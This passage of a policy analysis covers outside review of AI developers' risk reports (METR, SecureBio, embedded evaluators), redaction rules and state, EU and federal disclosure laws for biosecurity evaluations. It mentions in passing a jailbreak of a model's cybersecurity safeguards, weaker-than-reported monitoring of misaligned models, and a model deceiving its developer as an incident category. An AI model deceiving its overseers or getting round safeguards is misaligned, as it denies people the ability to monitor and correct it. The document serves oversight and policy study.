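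In a full external review, Anthropic can withhold a passage of the report from reviewers only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights, not just because the passage is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers receive the report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also answer four questions about the redactions:

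1. What did Anthropic remove, in general terms, and how much?
2. Do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave publicly?
3. Did Anthropic weigh its own need for secrecy fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
4. Do any of the redactions matter to the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

Suppose Anthropic removed a pathogen's name and the size of a control group from a biology section, citing public safety for both. The reviewers could report that safety justified the first redaction but not the second, without revealing either detail. This would give readers some protection against a company that hides an embarrassing fact by calling it dangerous.

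The fourth question covers only redactions connected to a disagreement, so the policy doesn't require reviewers to tell readers when they agree with Anthropic because of evidence the public can't see.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management that helps choose the board. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic says reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That wording would still allow a group that gets most of its income from them.

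### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic has to arrange a full review of a Risk Report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report or section, according to Anthropic.

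Neither condition concerns biology. A model could cross both thresholds for biological weapons, and Anthropic could remove most of the evidence about it, without triggering a compulsory review. But when both conditions hold, every section must go to at least one reviewer, including the two on chemical and biological weapons. Heavy redaction of the section on AI research would therefore be enough to get the biology sections reviewed.

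On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress to which automated research plausibly contributed a lot.

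The February and August Risk Reports came before that statement. The next report is due under the policy by mid-February 2027, and if it is significantly redacted, the policy appears to require outside review of its biology sections. This is uncertain because the rule applies to reports about models that have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic's statement was about its rate of progress and future models. The company could argue that no model in the next report has crossed the threshold by itself. That reading would be strained, since the definition includes the rate of progress, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

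### METR's reviews

The best examples of confidential review come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the public version with the full one. METR (2026) again received non-public evidence when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it commented on the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

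In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covers automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public report as the update described. Reviewers can therefore prompt a developer to improve its own report, as well as publish criticism of it.

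METR's review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of the August Risk Report, published on October 20, 2026, shows most clearly what confidential access can add. The section covers the risk that a model will pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from very low to low, The Next Web reported. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

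METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to find out. METR could correct that impression without publishing the examples.

Another example is the section on automated research, whose public and private versions Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the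 catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A biology section could mislead readers in the same way. If a model scored 0.79 on a virology task with a threshold of 0.80, the phrase "below our threshold" would be accurate, but anyone who saw the score would be much less reassured.

METR published these reviews 67 and 83 days after the Risk Report, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then. A review this late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't inform the decision to release a model.

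### What reviewers can't pass on

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. That right fills the gap in the policy's fourth question. The study includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

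Readers of the study know how much of the argument is hidden, but they can't check it. On November 27, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declining to give the committee the unredacted study or the missing information. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

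Although the committee represents the public, it learned no more than any other reader. The secrets in this case were commercial. A company could give a better excuse for withholding biological evidence, and legislators would find that refusal harder to challenge.

### Reviews of the biology sections

These METR reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, and none assesses a biology section. The closest known equivalent for biology is SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. Outside analysts cite it as a description of how an assessor with all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions could reach public conclusions about the risk.

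Anthropic's model reports have less outside review of this kind. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, the company gave outside groups a nearly final version to assess for some other dangers, such as the model acting autonomously. It disclosed no independent assessment of its non-public evidence about chemical and biological weapons, even though the CB-2 verdict depended mainly on experts' conversations with the model, which the public can't read. A virologist with access to those conversations could have told readers whether the model really lacked new ideas and judged strategy badly, without repeating its suggestions.

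However, reviewers who only read confidential documents can miss problems that the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic wrote the February Risk Report without knowing that its biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, so a reviewer with the unredacted version would have read the same mistaken account. To find the problem, someone would have had to send test prompts through the contractors' accounts or inspect the logs.

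### Reviewers inside the company

Embedded evaluators could do some of that checking, because they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of work.

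In October, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that the company can't veto their reports.

Anthropic works with both METR and SecureBio. Of the two, only SecureBio specialises in biology, but Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. METR's arrangement, the strongest so far, therefore covers biology only as far as METR's staff choose to examine it and can judge it.

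OpenAI's embedded assessments also lack a biosecurity organisation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models under a separate arrangement.

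### SecureBio and the government institutes

SecureBio follows a standard that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and another without safety training or filters. It states which versions it received and tells readers if it considers its access insufficient.

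SecureBio sometimes asks developers to cover its costs, and discloses whether they did. Payment never depends on the results. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, but shows developers the report before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. When publication is appropriate, it issues its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context. It corrects its reports publicly, and may refuse to run a test if it thinks the developer could misuse the material.

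The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have public funding, so they don't need developers' money. Governments also have intelligence about who is trying to make weapons, which a private group would rarely see. But both bodies still need developers' consent to test unreleased models.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. People in Britain feared that only Washington would review the most advanced models. Anthropic later changed its mind, and the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A regulator could have required access without waiting for the company to agree.

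The American government has been less open about its approach. Semafor also reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right had jointly asked for its release.

| Reviewer | Access | Funding | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, under its general terms | Versions close to release, and versions without safeguards if the developer agrees | Sometimes the developer covers costs | Biological abilities and safeguards | Own report, without confidential business information or hazardous details |
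| UK AI Security Institute | What the developer agrees to | British government | Several kinds of risk | Publishes some findings |
| CAISI | What the developer agrees to | US government | Mainly national security risks | The government decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Mustn't depend financially on Anthropic | Company-wide risk assessment | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
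| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | What each agreement covers | Unclear | Agreed with OpenAI | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

### Can these reviewers be independent?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

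METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends.

METR's record so far is better than this criticism would predict. It has told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that the company might have crossed a threshold earlier than it admitted. However, METR agreed in its reviews of both Risk Reports that the risk was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell.

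SecureBio has a different conflict of interest. *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organisation, lists three tests in Anthropic's chemical and biological evaluations that the organisation helped to create, including the long virology tasks and the test of evading DNA screening. If SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's conclusions from those tests, it would partly be assessing its own work. But it would understand the tests better than almost anyone else, so excluding it would lose some of the best available expertise.

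The shortage of qualified people makes such conflicts hard to avoid. A reviewer of a biology section needs to understand both virology and how AI tests go wrong, and the company must trust them with dangerous details. Anthropic can also withhold legally restricted passages even from its reviewers, and a section on biological weapons is likely to contain some, so a biologist without a government security clearance might be unable to read the most important pages.

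### Leaks, narrow scope and ignored findings

Every additional reviewer is another possible source of leaks. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses.

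A stolen attack plan could do lasting harm, which is a good reason to have outside biology reviewers work on the developer's premises and equipment. But Anthropic already shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so the risk of theft isn't a strong reason to have no reviewers.

The developer also influences what reviewers examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often set the scope of outside tests and that access varies between developers. If a company asks an assessor to examine a model's refusals, for example, the assessor may never see how the company handles contractors' accounts. The paper also notes that no rule makes companies act on the findings. When SecureBio found a version of GPT-6.2 Astra too willing to help, OpenAI replaced it voluntarily.

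A good review requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. If a test is repeatable, a second group can discover that the first was wrong. No other outside group can check METR's judgement about the withheld monitoring examples in this way unless Anthropic gives it access too.

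### Proposed remedies

SecureBio wants the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or deploys. Most large developers want government customers, so the requirement could influence them without a law covering the whole industry. It wouldn't affect a company with no interest in selling to the government, such as a foreign developer of open-weight models.

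SecureBio also proposes legal protection for developers that submit their models for testing and fix the problems that testers find. At present, a company that discovers a danger may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, so protection would make it more willing to look for dangers. But the company would also have a reason to choose a lenient tester, and the government would have to decide which testers were good enough.

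Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies check AI systems against safety benchmarks and companies whose systems pass earn a seal of approval. The scheme could have the same problem if developers can choose who checks their systems.

Better procedures might also prevent rushed decisions by governments. According to SecureBio, US officials raised concerns in informal talks that users could get round the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise in a similar way over a biological danger, which would be harder to measure. Standard tests and established reviewers would at least give officials some evidence to start from.

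Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed system for paying independent evaluators, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If all large developers paid into a common fund and a separate body chose the reviewers, no reviewer's pay would depend on pleasing one company. The fund could also pay to train more biologists for the work.

Anthropic could make some improvements without new institutions. It could require outside review whenever a report covers a model past CB-1 or CB-2 and the biology sections are significantly redacted. Its Trust can already request such a review under the current policy. Anthropic could also give SecureBio the same publication rights as METR, and ask biology reviewers to state which of their conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, even when they agree with the company.

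## What the law requires developers to publish or report

Developers began publishing their biosecurity evaluations voluntarily, but the law now requires some of that reporting. California's law on advanced AI has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. These state laws require large developers to write their own safety policies, follow them, publish summaries of what they found, and report certain incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act also covers biological risk. None of these laws prescribes a particular test.

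### California's SB 53

The main duties in California fall on a "large frontier developer". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Information that is already public in a similar form doesn't count, so a developer could argue that a model that only repeats textbook virology poses no catastrophic risk under the law. That argument would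 be much weaker for a model that can find the mistake in a user's own failed experiment, because nobody has published that diagnosis.

Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries can appear in a system card. Google published safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. If it did the same today with a model above the computing threshold, it would be breaking the law.

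But a summary can leave out nearly everything that STREAM asks for, including baselines, sample sizes and elicitation. Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its older models, which omitted the human experts' scores, might well satisfy SB 53 unless a court found the omission materially misleading. The developer also decides, in its own safety framework, when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It could reasonably decide that retraining a classifier isn't enough. In that case, the changes SecureBio measured in Claude Opus 5.5 within a week wouldn't have required public notice.

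California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has already changed its threshold for novel biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might significantly help such attackers, but it placed the models below the new threshold.

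Mowshowitz thinks the new wording reasonably describes the main danger, but he worries about considering only that danger. He also expects any leading company to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it does require the company to publish its reasons, which gives critics something specific to dispute.

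Smaller developers have far fewer duties. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must still report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Specialised biological models, which especially worried the Johns Hopkins Center, fall outside the law because it covers only models trained on broad data for general use.

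A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the original for five years. These grounds cover most good reasons for secrecy and don't include avoiding embarrassment. But the law doesn't assign anyone outside the company to compare the two versions, so a developer that hid a badly designed task by claiming that publishing it would endanger the public would probably not be caught.

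### What California's government learns in confidence

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

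The legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law on the grounds that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines information about the incidents without naming the companies.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as any of four kinds of event. Three involve harm that has already occurred: theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

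If a company discovers that a customer is using its model to make a biological weapon, but nobody has been hurt yet, that isn't a critical safety incident on a plain reading of SB 53. The 24-hour rule might not apply either, because it covers only events that already meet the definition. SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to call the police, though it probably would anyway. Anthropic voluntarily told governments about the first case in its September misuse report.

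The law also bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. These protections could help expose a failure that fits none of the reporting categories, if someone on the safety team knows about it and is willing to speak.

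### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds, the same definition of an incident and nearly the same rules on redaction. But it requires somewhat more detail about a developer's safety framework, shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It has no section protecting whistleblowers.

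The reports go to a new office, funded by large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to require baselines in model reports, or notice when a safeguard fails, without a new statute. The limits of the power are uncertain, and a company could challenge a rule that went much further than the law.

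Illinois is the third state to use the same basic template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois law adds an annual independent audit to that template. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind.

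The audits begin on January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

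An outside auditor will be able to see whether a redaction in a biology section hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. But the auditor's main job is to judge whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks, model reports and redactions, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have access to experts in the safety of advanced models, though none of them has to be a biologist.

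State officials may see less than the auditor does. The law entitles them to the audit report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, but it's unclear how they would obtain them.

It is also unclear when the rules on model reports take effect, because they have no start date of their own. Developers must register from January 2027 but don't need a published framework until 2028. The model report rules could apply from the beginning, but they require summaries of assessments made under a framework that developers don't yet need to have.

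### The European Union

The EU relies more on confidential reports to a regulator. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, are presumed to fall in this category, whatever the company's revenue. Companies that put these models on the market, called "providers" in the Act, must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office.

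A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Under the 2025 edition, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce the risks. So a company could comply fully while telling the public less about its biological tests than SB 53 would require.

The Office doesn't necessarily get good information either. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and communicate them to the Office. It identifies three resulting problems. Methods, baselines and formats differ, so officials struggle to compare companies. Companies concentrate on evaluating the ordinary public product and less consistently evaluate settings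 such as trusted access programmes, where the level of risk may differ. Officials can also see little of how companies monitor new biological findings, pass them to decision-makers and respond.

GovAI makes nine recommendations. Several of its priorities concern reporting:

- Providers should report biological uplift in a standard format.
- They should report how well their safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at biological misuse.
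- They should set up processes for monitoring biological risks after release, escalating them within the company and reporting incidents.

It also calls for each capability threshold to be tied to a named response, which would make it harder for a company to decide what crossing a threshold means after it has already done so.

A standard format would be especially useful for uplift trials, which STREAM doesn't cover. It could, for example, require every provider to report the control group's result, which Anthropic's written account of its virus protocol trial omitted. These reports would go to the AI Office, so the public would see only what the published summaries included. Some of the recommendations also depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

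| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 for registration, 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who must disclose biological results | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
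| What they publish | Safety framework, and summaries of assessments and results | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries where necessary |
| What only government receives | Incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Framework, model reports and serious incidents |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets and details that endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that the law protects | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the original | Under the Code, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
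| Who checks | Attorney general, who can sue | Attorney general and a new state office | Annual auditor, state agency and attorney general | AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, in an earlier version of the bill | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

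The Illinois penalties come from the Illinois General Assembly's earlier text, which also made failing to hold an audit a punishable violation.

The maximum penalties are much larger in Europe than in the United States. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that California counts as large. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. Clinical trial sponsors often ignored their reporting duties when nobody enforced them. The American fines are low enough that publicity may deter a large developer more than the fine itself.

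### Would these laws have revealed the classifier gap?

Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company announced this in August. The gap is a good test of these laws because Anthropic found it itself and could choose when to disclose it. Only the Californian and European rules were in force in April, so applying the New York and Illinois laws to this case is hypothetical. A court or regulator might reject any of the interpretations given here.

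| Law | Reportable as an incident? | Other duty that might have applied | Who would have learned, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | Summary of risk from internal use | The state, in confidence, at the next scheduled report |
| New York | Probably not | Same | Same |
| Illinois | Probably not | Same, plus the audit | The state as above, and the public after the next annual audit |
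| EU | Probably not | Updated model report under the Code | The AI Office, in confidence, once Anthropic had updated the report |

The gap falls outside the state definitions because Anthropic found no clear misuse, and therefore no harm. However, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, reported by The Next Web, that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. If someone had used that access to carry out a deadly attack, the company would have had to report it within days, but it had no such duty while an attack could still be prevented.

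In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. This probably wasn't reportable either, because nobody took the model's weights and there were no known injuries.

The duty to summarise risks from internal use comes closer to applying. SB 53 doesn't define internal use, but its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development. Contractors who rate answers for training seem to fit that exception, so their access may count as internal use. If so, Anthropic would have had to send California a summary once it had reassessed the risk.

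All three states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low in February, while the classifiers were still off. It didn't know about the gap, although someone might argue that a reasonable company would have checked. It's harder to decide whether leaving the rating uncorrected after April also counts as a misleading statement, because the laws don't mention corrections.

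An Illinois audit would have been the most likely way for the public to learn about the gap. If Anthropic's framework required classifiers on that traffic, an auditor who knew about the gap would have had to report that Anthropic had not followed the framework. But an annual audit might have come nearly a year after the discovery, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the gap after about four months. An audit before April would probably have missed it, because the law guarantees auditors access to materials but has no provision for testing models.

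In Europe, a serious incident also has to involve actual harm. However, under the Code, signatories, including Anthropic, should update a model report when they have reason to think the case for accepting a risk has been materially undermined. Switching off a main safeguard for 50,000 people seems to qualify. Anthropic could reply that it considered the gap very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The AI Office couldn't have fined Anthropic in April for taking that view, because its power to fine these providers began only in August.

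### Federal bills and proposals

No federal law requires AI developers to publish biosecurity evaluations. Existing laws target people who make biological weapons. Fortune (2026) describes a 1989 act that made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the PATRIOT Act made it easier to prosecute people for having dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon.

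The main federal biosecurity bill of 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, concerns suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in February, and NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorsed it. Better checks on DNA orders could stop an attacker who had used any AI model, even an open-weight one with no safeguards, but they wouldn't give the public any information about the models.

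In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules but didn't name a federal bill to support (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The four bills it endorsed were all Californian. The only one about biological threats, AB 1864, would require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. Two others could indirectly affect the testing of AI models. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent bodies to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors.

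Lehane wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Until it does, he hopes states will adopt similar rules that Congress can later copy, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He also wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI abilities.

Anthropic's more specific proposal from June would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. They would have to test their models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and publish summaries of the results. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months. Its public version should let readers follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone who had seen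 everything.

The June proposal is stricter than the company's own policy, which requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances. Every covered developer would regularly have to give at least one independent evaluator access to its unredacted risk report and most capable models, and let the evaluator publish a review. To discourage companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

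Anthropic is less demanding about incidents. It suggests a 15-day reporting deadline, the same as California's and much longer than New York's. A theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, but a safeguard failure like Anthropic's own classifier gap still wouldn't, and the public would have to wait for the next risk report to learn about it.

The two companies have a commercial interest in these rules. Both already do much of what they propose, so the burden would fall more heavily on rivals that disclose less. Legislators should check whether the definitions suit the companies that wrote them, but this interest isn't a reason to reject the proposals, since the public knows least about those rivals.

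### The order against Claude Fable

The federal government has also acted against models without using any of these procedures. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who wasn't a US national. Anthropic described the order as an "export controls directive". The government had not made the order public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

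Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) attributed the order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and called it an unprecedented use of export control laws. Those laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, but Lutnick applied them to the use of a model.

The concern was a possible jailbreak of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, not a biological risk. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog later questioned the legal basis, partly because the order restricted the models themselves without specifying which controlled technology they might produce.

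RANE (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Anthropic planned to restore access to Fable 5 the next day. By then, customers worldwide had gone more than two weeks without the model.

The officials may have been right about the danger, but outsiders couldn't judge because they had neither the order nor the evidence for it. A jailbreak that gave people help with a biological weapon would better justify acting quickly and secretly, and publishing the method would be reckless. But the department could still publish its legal authority, the general kind of danger and what the company must do to have the order lifted. This information wouldn't help an attacker, and it would let Congress and the courts ask whether the response was proportionate.

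State law makes information about a model's risks public, but none of the three states explicitly gives officials the power to stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

### Publication, confidential reports or compulsory tests

California chose to require publication after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill to regulate the most powerful models. Newsom then convened a group of experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", much narrower than SB 1047, and reliant on transparency to ensure safety. Supporters can point out that this approach costs little and doesn't require state officials to judge virology tests. A legislature can also pass such a law without deciding which tests are good.

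The weakness of SB 53 is that developers decide which assessments they have to summarise. The law requires them to publish summaries of the assessments in their own frameworks, so a developer that commits to three easy tests has to summarise only those. Developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

Confidential reporting suits details that nobody should publish. A government can compare a company's account with its own intelligence about would-be attackers, and it can warn other developers about a jailbreak without showing the public how it works. Companies also have less reason to hide a mistake if it won't be publicized. That makes it easier to justify a broader definition of an incident, which could include a months-long lapse in safeguards that nobody exploited.

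However, the public can't tell whether officials understood a report or acted on it, and California's annual summary won't name companies. In the Vioxx case, the FDA had alarming evidence but required only precautions on the label. The American offices that will receive these reports specialise in emergencies and financial regulation, so they will need to hire or borrow people who understand biological weapons. A fair compromise would be to report safeguard failures to the government within days and to the public after a set period, once the developer has fixed them.

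Advocates of compulsory testing, including the groups that wrote to the Senate in September, think disclosure alone is too weak, because a developer can't disclose the results of a test it never ran. Opponents worry that the law would require companies to keep running today's tests long after they had stopped being informative. This is a serious concern, since Anthropic already intends to drop one of its biological tests over doubts about what the scores mean.

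This is a stronger argument against naming tests in a statute than against requiring them. A law could require developers to assess biological risk and leave the methods to an agency that can revise them every year. Anthropic suggests that rulemaking could keep such guidance up to date, and GovAI's proposals for the AI Office would work similarly. The agency would need competent staff and would have to keep some test questions secret, but developers would have to publish or report results that they hadn't chosen to produce.

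People disagree more about what should happen after a bad result. Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and offers legislators a range of options. An agency might be allowed to act only on specific grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and might have to persuade a court first. In an emergency it could act at once, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it. Critics of strong regulators would still object to giving officials that power. But the Fable order shows that officials may use such a power anyway, under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.
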